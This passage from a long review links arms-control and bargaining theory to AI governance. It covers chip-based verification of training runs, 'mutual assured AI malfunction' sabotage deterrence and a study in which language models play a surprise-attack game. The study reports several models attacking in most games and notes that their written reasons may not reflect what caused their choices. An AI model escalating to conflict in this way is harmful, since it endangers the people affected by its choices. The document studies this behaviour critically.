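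One of their examples shows why secrets are hard to use. Two players play one of two equally likely games over and over, and only the first player knows which. In game one, the first player wins 1 from the second player if he picks "top" and she picks "left". In game two, he wins 1 from her if he picks "bottom" and she picks "right". With any other combination, neither player wins anything.

If the first player always picks top in game one and bottom in game two, the second player will soon work out which game it is and choose the side that gives the first player nothing. In the long run, the first player can't do better than to ignore what he knows and toss a coin each round, which wins him a quarter on average. A government that knows it is strong has a similar problem, because it may reveal its strength by bargaining hard.

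Harsanyi worked for the agency too. In his 1994 Nobel lecture, he recalled that he was one of about ten young game theorists it employed as consultants, and that he developed his approach to incomplete information while in that role. He had noticed that each side in an arms negotiation knows its own strength and aims fairly well but may know little about the other's. In his method, each player has one of several possible "types", and all players start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is. The background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which Aumann and Schelling shared, credits Harsanyi with extending Nash equilibrium to games of incomplete information.

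Clifton uses Fey and Ramsay's theorem about states with secret strength, which relies on Harsanyi's types. Clifton also suggests that agents could commit to a bargaining rule that Harsanyi published in 1972 with Reinhard Selten, another of the agency's consultants. The agency therefore helped to pay for ideas that CLR's agenda depends on, although the agenda contains very little about arms control. This mathematical connection is well documented, but it doesn't show that Clifton read Schelling and Halperin. Harsanyi's method is just as useful for auctions and doesn't cover which weapons are dangerous.

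### Open Skies, a misplaced reference and a warhead test

Arms control appears in Clifton's agenda mostly as a source of examples. When he asks what history can teach about "mutual auditing", in which each side inspects the other, his main example is the Treaty on Open Skies. The treaty, signed in 1992, lets members fly aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military activity. It limits the sharpness of the pictures so that an observer can recognise a tank without learning much about its design. Any member can obtain copies. Clifton describes the flights as "unmanned", but he probably meant "unarmed", since the aircraft carry crews, along with observers from the country they fly over.

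The Open Skies Treaty is a useful precedent for AI systems that inspect each other's code, because its members had to decide how much an inspector should be able to see. It also shows that inspection can continue only while both sides allow it. The United States left in November 2020, ten months after Clifton's agenda came out, and Russia left the following year.

Clifton also refers readers to the literature on "confidence-building" measures in international security. His one example is "Confidence-building measures in mediation", a 1997 *Mediation Quarterly* article by Daryl Landau and Sy Landau about how mediators help people in a dispute trust each other. He also recommends the works it cites, which may be why the article was chosen, or somebody may have found it by searching for the phrase. Either way, the reference suggests that whoever chose it didn't know the security literature well.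 A specialist would more likely have named an agreement to announce military exercises in advance.

The third example is a 2014 paper by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, which Clifton cited among other work on zero-knowledge proofs for his button-pressing robots. They asked how inspectors could confirm that an object was a real nuclear warhead without learning how it was built.

Both sides first need one warhead that they accept as genuine, which inspectors might pick at random from a deployed missile. The method then compares other objects with it by sending neutrons through each one into a bank of detectors. This would normally produce a picture of the inside, so the owner secretly preloads each detector with a count that cancels the picture out.

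Suppose a genuine warhead lets 700 neutrons reach one detector and 400 reach another. The owner preloads the first detector with 300 and the second with 600, so both end at 1,000 when a genuine warhead is in place. Every other detector also ends at 1,000, so the inspectors see a uniform image. If a dummy let 900 neutrons reach the first detector, its count would be 1,200 and the inspectors would detect the fake.

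The owner could try to cheat by loading only 100 into that detector, to suit the dummy. So the owner has to prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use with the genuine warhead and which with the object under test. If one set suits the dummy, it will end up behind the genuine warhead half the time, and then neither picture will be blank. An owner who cheats this way has a one in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests.

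The hidden counts must also vary randomly in the right way, or small fluctuations in the totals could reveal something about the warhead's design. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston reported a successful experiment that used arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads.

The test shows only that two objects match, not that the first is genuine or that the owner has no other warheads hidden. Agents that exchange copies of their code have the same problem.

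In a footnote, Clifton cites the section on checking agreements without intruding in Ben Garfinkel's 2018 review of cryptography. He also reports Joshua Kroll and colleagues' view that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision was fair. So he knew that arms control had raised questions like his, though he didn't pursue them.

### From the Baruch Plan to checks on computer chips

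AI governance researchers used this history much more. In 2021 Dafoe and the historian Waqar Zaidi published *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the 1946 American plan that Dafoe's agenda had mentioned.

Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines onwards, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first and wanted to keep its veto. Each side asked the other to take the first risk, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

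Zaidi and Dafoe found that even radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology seems dangerous enough, but that some of this support may be weak or cynical. Secrecy limited what people could discuss. Scientists mattered, but they needed political skill to have much effect. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that policy on a powerful new technology would probably look more like muddling through than grand strategy.

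Baruch's plan belongs to a different tradition of arms control from Schelling and Halperin's work. Baruch wanted to take the bomb away from national governments, while Schelling and Halperin assumed that governments would keep it and asked how they could do so more safely. An AI treaty modelled on Baruch's plan might put the largest training projects under one international body, whereas one modelled on Schelling and Halperin would leave several countries with powerful systems and limit whatever made an early attack attractive.

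Both kinds of treaty need a way to detect cheating. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one for large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would take a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a record of the training that matched the fingerprints on them. The inspectors could check this record by repeating short stretches of the training. They would also have to track chips from the factory, since a developer could otherwise train a forbidden model on chips nobody knew about.

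Mauricio Baker drew on the history of nuclear arms control in a 2023 report on AI treaties. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying compliance with an AI agreement could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed before. The preparation included developing ways to inspect chips without exposing commercial or military secrets, much the same problem the warhead test was meant to solve.

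Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, are less confident about the technology. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they describe how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring their neutron emissions, which differed because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody can yet inspect an AI system in a comparable way, since experts have no agreed measurement that would reveal harmful behaviour in advance.

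Shavit and Baker avoid part of this difficulty by proposing checks on chips, which are physical objects. But a record of training can show how much computing a developer used without showing what the resulting model will do. An agreement to limit the size of models would therefore be easier to enforce than one to limit their behaviour.

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI researchers should work with arms control diplomats and lead the technical part. They acknowledge that it may be too early for binding limits and suggest that governments begin with confidence-building measures, such as openness about military AI research. They cite a 1961 work by Schelling for the basic idea that enemies can both gain from an agreement.

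### Deterrence by sabotage

Deterrence returned to the discussion in March 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. Its central idea is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might corrupt the training run, attack the data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the leading AI powers are already in this position and compares it to the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

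They also borrow some of the Cold War's precautions. They want governments to make clear which actions would lead to which responses, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack on one need not kill many people.

The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence fails on an important point. Wohlstetter wanted weapons that could survive an attack, whereas under MAIM an AI project has to remain vulnerable, because otherwise nobody could deter its owner.

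Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leading country gained lasting dominance and used it, and 20 from the conflict that sabotage would start. If sabotage is sure to work, the rival does better to attack once it thinks the chance of the larger loss is above 20 per cent. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold is 40 per cent. If it works less than a fifth of the time, sabotage never leaves the rival better off. A country could therefore escape the threat by protecting its data centres well enough, but a rival that expected this would have a reason to attack early, which is the old problem of preventive war caused by shifting power.

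Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, replied to the paper within days. They doubted that sabotage could reliably stop a determined AI programme, and thought that a policy of attacking such programmes would be more likely to destabilise relations than stabilise them.

Other critics focused on what a rival would need to know. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the proposed trigger, AI that rapidly improves AI, was too vague and might come too late for anyone to respond. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, pointed out that governments can't easily observe a rival's progress, so they might miss a real bid for dominance or attack in response to an imagined one. Schelling's model of nervous governments with unreliable warning systems describes the danger of a mistaken attack well.

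Fujimoto and Benz call MAIM a prominent example of arms control. That stretches the term, because sabotage needs no cooperation from the target. MAIM would fit better if rivals shared an understanding that none of them would secretly try to gain dominance, or attack without evidence that another was trying. Schelling counted unspoken restraints of this kind as arms control.

### Can a country promise restraint?

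In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) accept that fear of AI might lead a country to attack, and they propose to reduce that fear. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call such a threat "trampling".

The authors don't assume that this kind of dominance is possible. They point out that adversaries are likely to be unsure whether AI could give any country such power, whether the United States would get it, and whether it would then want to use it against them. This uncertainty makes reassurance easier. In the last example, a rival that thought sabotage would work attacked if it put the chance of domination above 20 per cent. If the rival is certain about the first two points, the United States has to convince it that the chance of hostile intent is below 20 per cent.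 If the rival puts the chance of each at one half, the United States only has to convince it that the chance of hostile intent is below 80 per cent.

The paper discusses two ways of making the promise believable. A country can accept costs that make its promise more convincing, or it can make trampling difficult or impossible for itself. Here the paper draws on the later theory of war, citing Fearon on tying one's hands, Powell on shifts in power, and Fey and Ramsay on private information.

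AI makes costly promises harder to rely on in two ways. A cost that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could feign restraint until it had the advantage and then break its word. A state's intentions may also change, although most signalling models treat them as fixed. Voters can replace a cautious president with an aggressive one, and power might change the intentions of a president already in office. Harsanyi's method made hidden intentions manageable by assigning each player a type, and Patell and Guest ask what happens when that type changes.

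Some of their proposals would need no new technology, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how an AI model should behave. They class others, including some kind of escrow, as speculative. They admit that reassurance would probably fail if a rival was sure the United States both would gain complete dominance and wanted to abuse it. They contrast their approach with that of Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who claim that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them, but don't consider whether a state could earn that trust.

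Jervis thought the arms controllers had neglected the danger that a state might attack because it fears what peace will bring. Both approaches respond to that danger. MAIM relies on this fear to discourage a bid for dominance, while restraint would try to ease it. *Demonstrating Restraint* also brings the two borrowings closer together, since it uses Fearon and Powell's theory for a purpose Schelling and Halperin would have recognised.

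### Why arms control took a different route

The division follows partly from the writers' stated aims. Clifton wrote that he was most concerned with failures of cooperation among advanced AI systems and their users, and that much of his agenda was theoretical. Fujimoto and Benz complain that AI researchers often concentrate on the distant effects of superintelligence and neglect existing military uses. They say they chose nuclear arms control as their model because its risks are comparable, it has a long record, and people in AI are already somewhat familiar with deterrence.

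The other explanations are inferences. Academic training probably mattered, since Dafoe is a political scientist and Zaidi a historian, while Clifton's agenda leans towards game theory and machine learning. The misplaced reference to mediation supports this, but a single reference is weak evidence.

The choice of problem seems a better explanation. Arms control limits things inspectors can count, such as missiles or chips, and requires governments that last long enough to negotiate. Two programs that meet once may have no weapons to limit and no time for a treaty. Each needs a way to predict whether the other will keep its commitments. Schelling asked this question about threats, and Fearon asked it about settlements.

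Clifton may also have thought that Fearon's article already gave him the useful part of the theory. It models the advantage of striking first in a way that is easier to adapt than Schelling and Halperin's discussion of particular weapons, but it doesn't explain how to design forces to remove that advantage. Clifton listed the balance between attack and defence among the things he wanted to forecast, and asked how it might affect conflict, but Schelling and Halperin had treated it as something enemies could agree to change.

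## Misperception, emotion and organisations as causes of war

In Fearon's account, states may lack information, but they use what they have sensibly, and each acts as a single decision-maker. Schelling and Halperin make the same assumptions about governments in their book on arms control. From the late 1960s, political scientists who drew on psychology or had studied particular crises closely came to doubt both assumptions. They found that some leaders misread clear signals or believed what suited them, and that government organisations sometimes did things their leaders had never intended.

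### How leaders misread each other

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) argues that leaders fit new evidence into what they already believe, so the same act can confirm opposite views. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state for most of the 1950s, tended to attribute Soviet concessions to weakness. Someone who reasons this way will see hardly any action by the other side as a sign of goodwill.

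Some reliance on earlier beliefs is reasonable. Suppose a peaceful government would make a certain concession 80 per cent of the time, and a hostile one 40 per cent of the time. After seeing the concession, an observer who had thought the government 50 per cent likely to be hostile should lower that estimate to 33 per cent, and one who had started at 90 per cent should lower it to 82. They still disagree, but neither has made a mistake. The second observer would be wrong to stay at 90 per cent by deciding that a hostile government would make the concession just as readily, as a trick. Jervis accepted that nobody can make sense of the world without relying on earlier beliefs. That makes it hard to say, even with hindsight, when a leader relied on them too much.

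Jervis also thought that leaders see other governments as more united and calculating than they are, and so mistake uncoordinated actions for a plan. Leaders know that other governments are hard to read, but they usually think their own peaceful intentions are obvious. This makes the security dilemma worse, because a government that is sure its neighbour understands its peaceful intentions will read the neighbour's alarm as a sign of hostility.

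In Fearon's account, a war can start because one side hides something. Jervis argues that leaders can misjudge even what isn't hidden, so a better way of revealing secrets would not be enough to prevent their mistakes.

### Errors that serve a need

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein were more interested in errors that come from a leader's needs. A leader who feels he has to challenge an opponent, perhaps to stay in office, may persuade himself that the opponent will back down. Psychologists call this motivated error. Lebow's examples include Argentina's military government, which was in serious trouble at home when it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 and did not expect Britain to fight for them.

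In Ellsberg's threat game, described earlier, the target loses 5 by yielding and 10 if it refuses and is punished, so it should yield if it thinks punishment is more than 50 per cent likely. If the evidence points to 70 per cent, a cool-headed target yields, but a leader who can't accept the consequences of yielding may convince himself that the likelihood is only 40 per cent and refuse. Ellsberg treated the stakes and the estimate as separate numbers, but here the stakes affect the estimate. Adding pressure may therefore also strengthen the target's need to believe that the threat is empty.

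Lebow and Stein, in *Rational Deterrence Theory* (1989), listed four assumptions that theories of deterrence generally make about a possible attacker: that it chooses suitable means to its ends, takes risks for gain, is free of constraints at home, and knows whether it is the challenger or the defender. They thought the evidence contradicted all four. The fourth assumption fails if both sides believe they are defending what is theirs, and each will then see the other's deterrent threat as aggression.

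Many earlier critics had said that governments used deterrence badly or in the wrong places. Lebow went further and said that the strategy was seriously flawed by nature, and that reformulating the theory would not fix it.

### Governments as organisations

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis in three ways. The first was the familiar account, which treats each government as a single actor with a purpose, and Allison named Schelling among those who reasoned this way. The second treated government actions as the output of large organisations following routines, and the third treated them as the result of bargaining among officials who wanted different things.

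The Soviet missile sites in Cuba show what the second account can add. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but the crews built the sites in a standard layout and without camouflage, which helped American analysts recognise them from the air. Allison argued that the crews built the sites as they did at home, where their procedures didn't call for camouflage. Someone looking for a deliberate purpose might instead conclude that Moscow wanted the Americans to see the missiles.

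In 1968 RAND published an early version of Allison's argument, one of the best-known criticisms of how its own strategists reasoned. The criticism applies to Schelling's threats that leave something to chance. Schelling knew that leaders don't fully control their forces in a crisis, and he wanted them to exploit this by raising and lowering the risk. If Allison was right, leaders may not know how much risk they are creating, or that their own forces have just added to it.

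### What can a case study show?

In January 1989 the journal *World Politics* published a symposium on whether such findings had refuted rational deterrence theory. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, said the findings had not refuted it. They valued case studies for suggesting what a theory should explain, but denied that case studies could test one.

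Their main objection was to the choice of cases. Suppose a hundred governments are tempted to attack, and threats stop ninety of them before a crisis begins. A historian who studies only the crises will look at the other ten and find that deterrence failed every time. Scholars also disagreed about what counted as a failure. One study counted the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan and shelled by China, as a success for deterrence, and another counted it as a failure. Lebow left it out because he didn't think it was acute enough.

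Achen and Snidal also argued that the theory is about what leaders do, so it can be right even if no leader ever calculates expected utility. They disagreed with each other about how often leaders make such calculations. They distrusted leaders' accounts of their own reasons. To show how easily such a story can be made to fit, they invented a rational account of President Kennedy's thinking. They noted that nobody had rebutted it, but that didn't mean any evidence supported it.

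They admitted that the theory was unfinished, and cited fellow theorist Harrison Wagner's remark that "the rational theory of deterrence" did not exist. They compared the theory to Newton's laws, which people could believe before physicists understood gravity.

Jervis conceded part of this in *Rational Deterrence* (1989). He wrote that many of the findings contradicted the older strategic theory but were consistent with some rational theory. Others fitted no rational theory, because leaders often chose poor means to their own ends and behaved inconsistently. He added that a rational theory takes an actor's values, beliefs and calculations as given, so researchers still have to establish them empirically.

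He also questioned a comparison that Achen and Snidal had borrowed from the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage, which likened statesmen to skilled athletes who play as if they had solved the equations of motion, though they have never seen them. Jervis replied that statesmen face far more complicated problems, far fewer times, and seldom get clear feedback. He found a further problem in Achen and Snidal's claim that deterrence theory influenced policy. If governments had to learn to act as the theory predicts, the theory could not explain what they did before they learned it.

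Fearon (2002) thought he could settle the argument about evidence. A government considering a challenge will already have noticed how much the defender cares about the issue. If it goes ahead even though the defender plainly cares a great deal, it is probably very determined, and a further threat is unlikely to stop it. Threats made during a crisis will therefore tend to fail where they are most believable. A historian who saw credible threats failing would conclude that rational choice theory was wrong, even though rational choices had produced the pattern. Fearon faulted the classical theory for leaving this out. His argument weakens the critics' evidence from failed threats, but it doesn't show that the leaders in those crises reasoned well.

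Some later theorists kept the mathematics and changed the assumptions. *Reconciling rationality with deterrence*, by Frank Zagare, called the classical theory logically inconsistent and proposed a version that applied rationality throughout. *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* instead brought psychology into the formal models, rebuilding three standard deterrence games with prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose under risk. In prospect theory, people facing losses tend to gamble, because a loss of 10 feels less than twice as bad as a loss of 5. If the target in Ellsberg's example weighed losses using the curve that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992, it would yield only when the risk exceeded about 54 per cent, instead of 50. This calculation leaves aside the way people distort probabilities.

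### What Clifton used instead

Clifton cites none of this dispute. His references omit Allison, Lebow, Stein, Achen and Snidal, and he uses Jervis's 1976 book only for the balance between attack and defence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 list of the causes of conflict has no separate heading for misperception. Dafoe came closer to engaging with the dispute in 2018, when he cited Scott Sagan on nuclear organisations and their accidents and thanked Duncan Snidal, among others.

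Clifton does accept the critics' starting point, writing that advanced AI systems or the people operating them may not behave like rational agents. A system produced by something like evolution might follow a messy set of rules of thumb that no utility function describes well. He doesn't expect human overseers to bargain rationally in any systematic way either. He leaves the matter to two later parts of the agenda, one on training AI systems among other agents and one on systems with people in the loop.

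In those parts Clifton discusses behavioural game theory, the experimental study of how people play games. He notes that people often settle on different bargains from those that Nash or Kalai and Smorodinsky would recommend. Another of his examples is a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to, say, two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to say 0. But a player who expects an average of 50 will say 33, and one who expects others to say 33 will say 22. Experiments suggest that people assume others think fewer steps ahead than they do themselves. Clifton asks whether they would still assume this about a computer they believed to be highly intelligent.

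Behavioural game theory covers only part of what the critics meant, though it is a natural choice for someone used to working with payoff tables. Players in a laboratory usually know the rules and the payoff for each outcome, whereas the leaders Jervis describes may be wrong about which game they are playing.

Clifton cites two experiments as evidence closer to war. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), Kai Quek varied Fearon's two main causes separately in the laboratory. People fought much more often when they couldn't bind themselves to a settlement, which is the result Clifton reports. Quek also found that, when power was shifting, private information made no significant difference to how often they fought. This second result fits less well with a research programme that gives the two causes roughly equal weight.

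*Emotions and the Microfoundations of Commitment Problems* (2017), by Jonathan Renshon, Julia Lee and Dustin Tingley, reports the other experiment. Subjects bargained while the balance of power changed, and the researchers measured their emotional arousal through skin conductance. Subjects rejected offers when they expected the other side to grow stronger, as Fearon's theory predicts. But more aroused subjects looked ahead less well, so they may have been less prone to this kind of war.

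The earlier example of a declining state shows how that could happen. State A could expect 1.3 from fighting at once and at most 1.2 from two periods of peace, so it attacked. Suppose A is too agitated to think about the second period. Fighting then looks worth 0.6, which is 0.7 minus the 0.1 lost in war, so A will accept an offer of 0.7. B later cuts A's share to 0.2, leaving A with only 0.9 in total, but there is no war. Because emotion can also prevent war, it is not simply another cause to add to Fearon's list. Clifton cites the experiment without mentioning this result.

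### Would capable systems make the same mistakes?

The best reason for leaving psychology out is that theories of ideal agents give definite answers. Fey and Ramsay could prove that, under certain conditions, no procedure guarantees peace. Nobody could prove that about agents who might make any kind of mistake. Results about ideal agents also identify dangers that better reasoning alone won't remove, and those matter most to someone who expects AI systems to reason very well.

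Capable systems may also lose the human biases. Jervis's answer to the comparison with athletes supports this possibility. A statesman gets few chances to learn, but software can play a game millions of times and learn from a clear score after each one, so it might well come to act as if it had solved the equations. But a war between powerful AI systems would be as rare and as unclear in its lessons as any war between states, so a system would have to apply what it had learned from simpler games.

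Training could also give AI systems human habits. Clifton worried that agents trained alongside other agents might learn to punish unfairness at their own expense, as people do. Language models could learn such habits from the human writing in their training data as well.

### Language models in a game of surprise attack

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had copies of four language models play a game much like Schelling's problem of surprise attack. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes from best to worst without giving numbers: attacking a peaceful opponent, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. In Schelling's version, peace was the best outcome, so Chupilkin's agents have more reason to attack.

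Each game lasted at most ten rounds, but in the basic version the agents didn't know how long it would last. Chupilkin changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, announcing the number of rounds, or letting the agents send public messages. Each model played each version twenty times, for a total of 320 games. The table gives the percentage that ended in war. The figures for single models are calculated from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

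| | Basic game | Three agents | Ten rounds announced | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

The games with an announced end support the case for ideal agents. Attacking is the better choice in every round by backward induction. All 80 of these games ended in war, 60 of them in the first round, and some of the models wrote out the argument step by step. Dresher and Flood's two players, who knew they had a hundred rounds, cooperated much of the time. The models followed backward induction more closely than these two people did, though a defection didn't end play in Dresher and Flood's game.

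In the basic game, where nobody knows how long play will last, theory allows both war and peace. An agent that expects an attack should attack, and one that expects a long peace may do better to wait. Given the same instructions, GPT-5 nearly always went to war and Sonnet never did. Researchers can't predict from game theory which models will go to war, so they have to observe how each one behaves, much as Jervis had argued about statesmen.

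Chupilkin concludes that communication reduced war from 65 per cent of games to 42.5 per cent because the agents used messages to build trust. The timing of the wars makes this explanation doubtful. According to the description of the game, agents could read each other's messages only from the second round on, but 51 of the 52 wars in the basic game began in the first round, as did 33 of the 34 in the games with messages. The whole difference of 18 wars therefore arose before any agent had read a message. The prospect of communication may have made the agents more patient, or the change in the prompt may have affected them in some other way.

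Adding a third agent makes war more likely partly because one more player can start it. If each copy of a model had attacked as often as in the basic game, and independently of the others, three agents would have gone to war in about 71 per cent of games. The actual rate was 81.3 per cent, so the models did become more aggressive, but by less than the raw comparison suggests.

Chupilkin cautions that language models are not states and that the results might change with the wording of the prompt. The explanations the models wrote before choosing are generated text and may not reveal what caused the choice. With only twenty games per cell, even Sonnet's record of no wars in the basic game is compatible with a true war rate of up to about 14 per cent. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may play differently.

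Other researchers have used more realistic scenarios. Chupilkin's review of this work reports that language models in wargames often escalate readily, and that they differ considerably. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues put several hundred foreign policy scenarios to seven models, and some recommended escalation much more often than others. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with more than two hundred national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive. This second comparison is more useful for Clifton's question because it measures the models against humans.

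Chupilkin's game can't show whether language models misread each other in the way Jervis described, because the prompt gives every agent the ranking of outcomes. To test that, a researcher would have to leave an agent unsure of its opponent's preferences, show it an ambiguous move such as a partial withdrawal, and see whether agents with different expectations interpreted the same move differently, some as goodwill and others as a trick.
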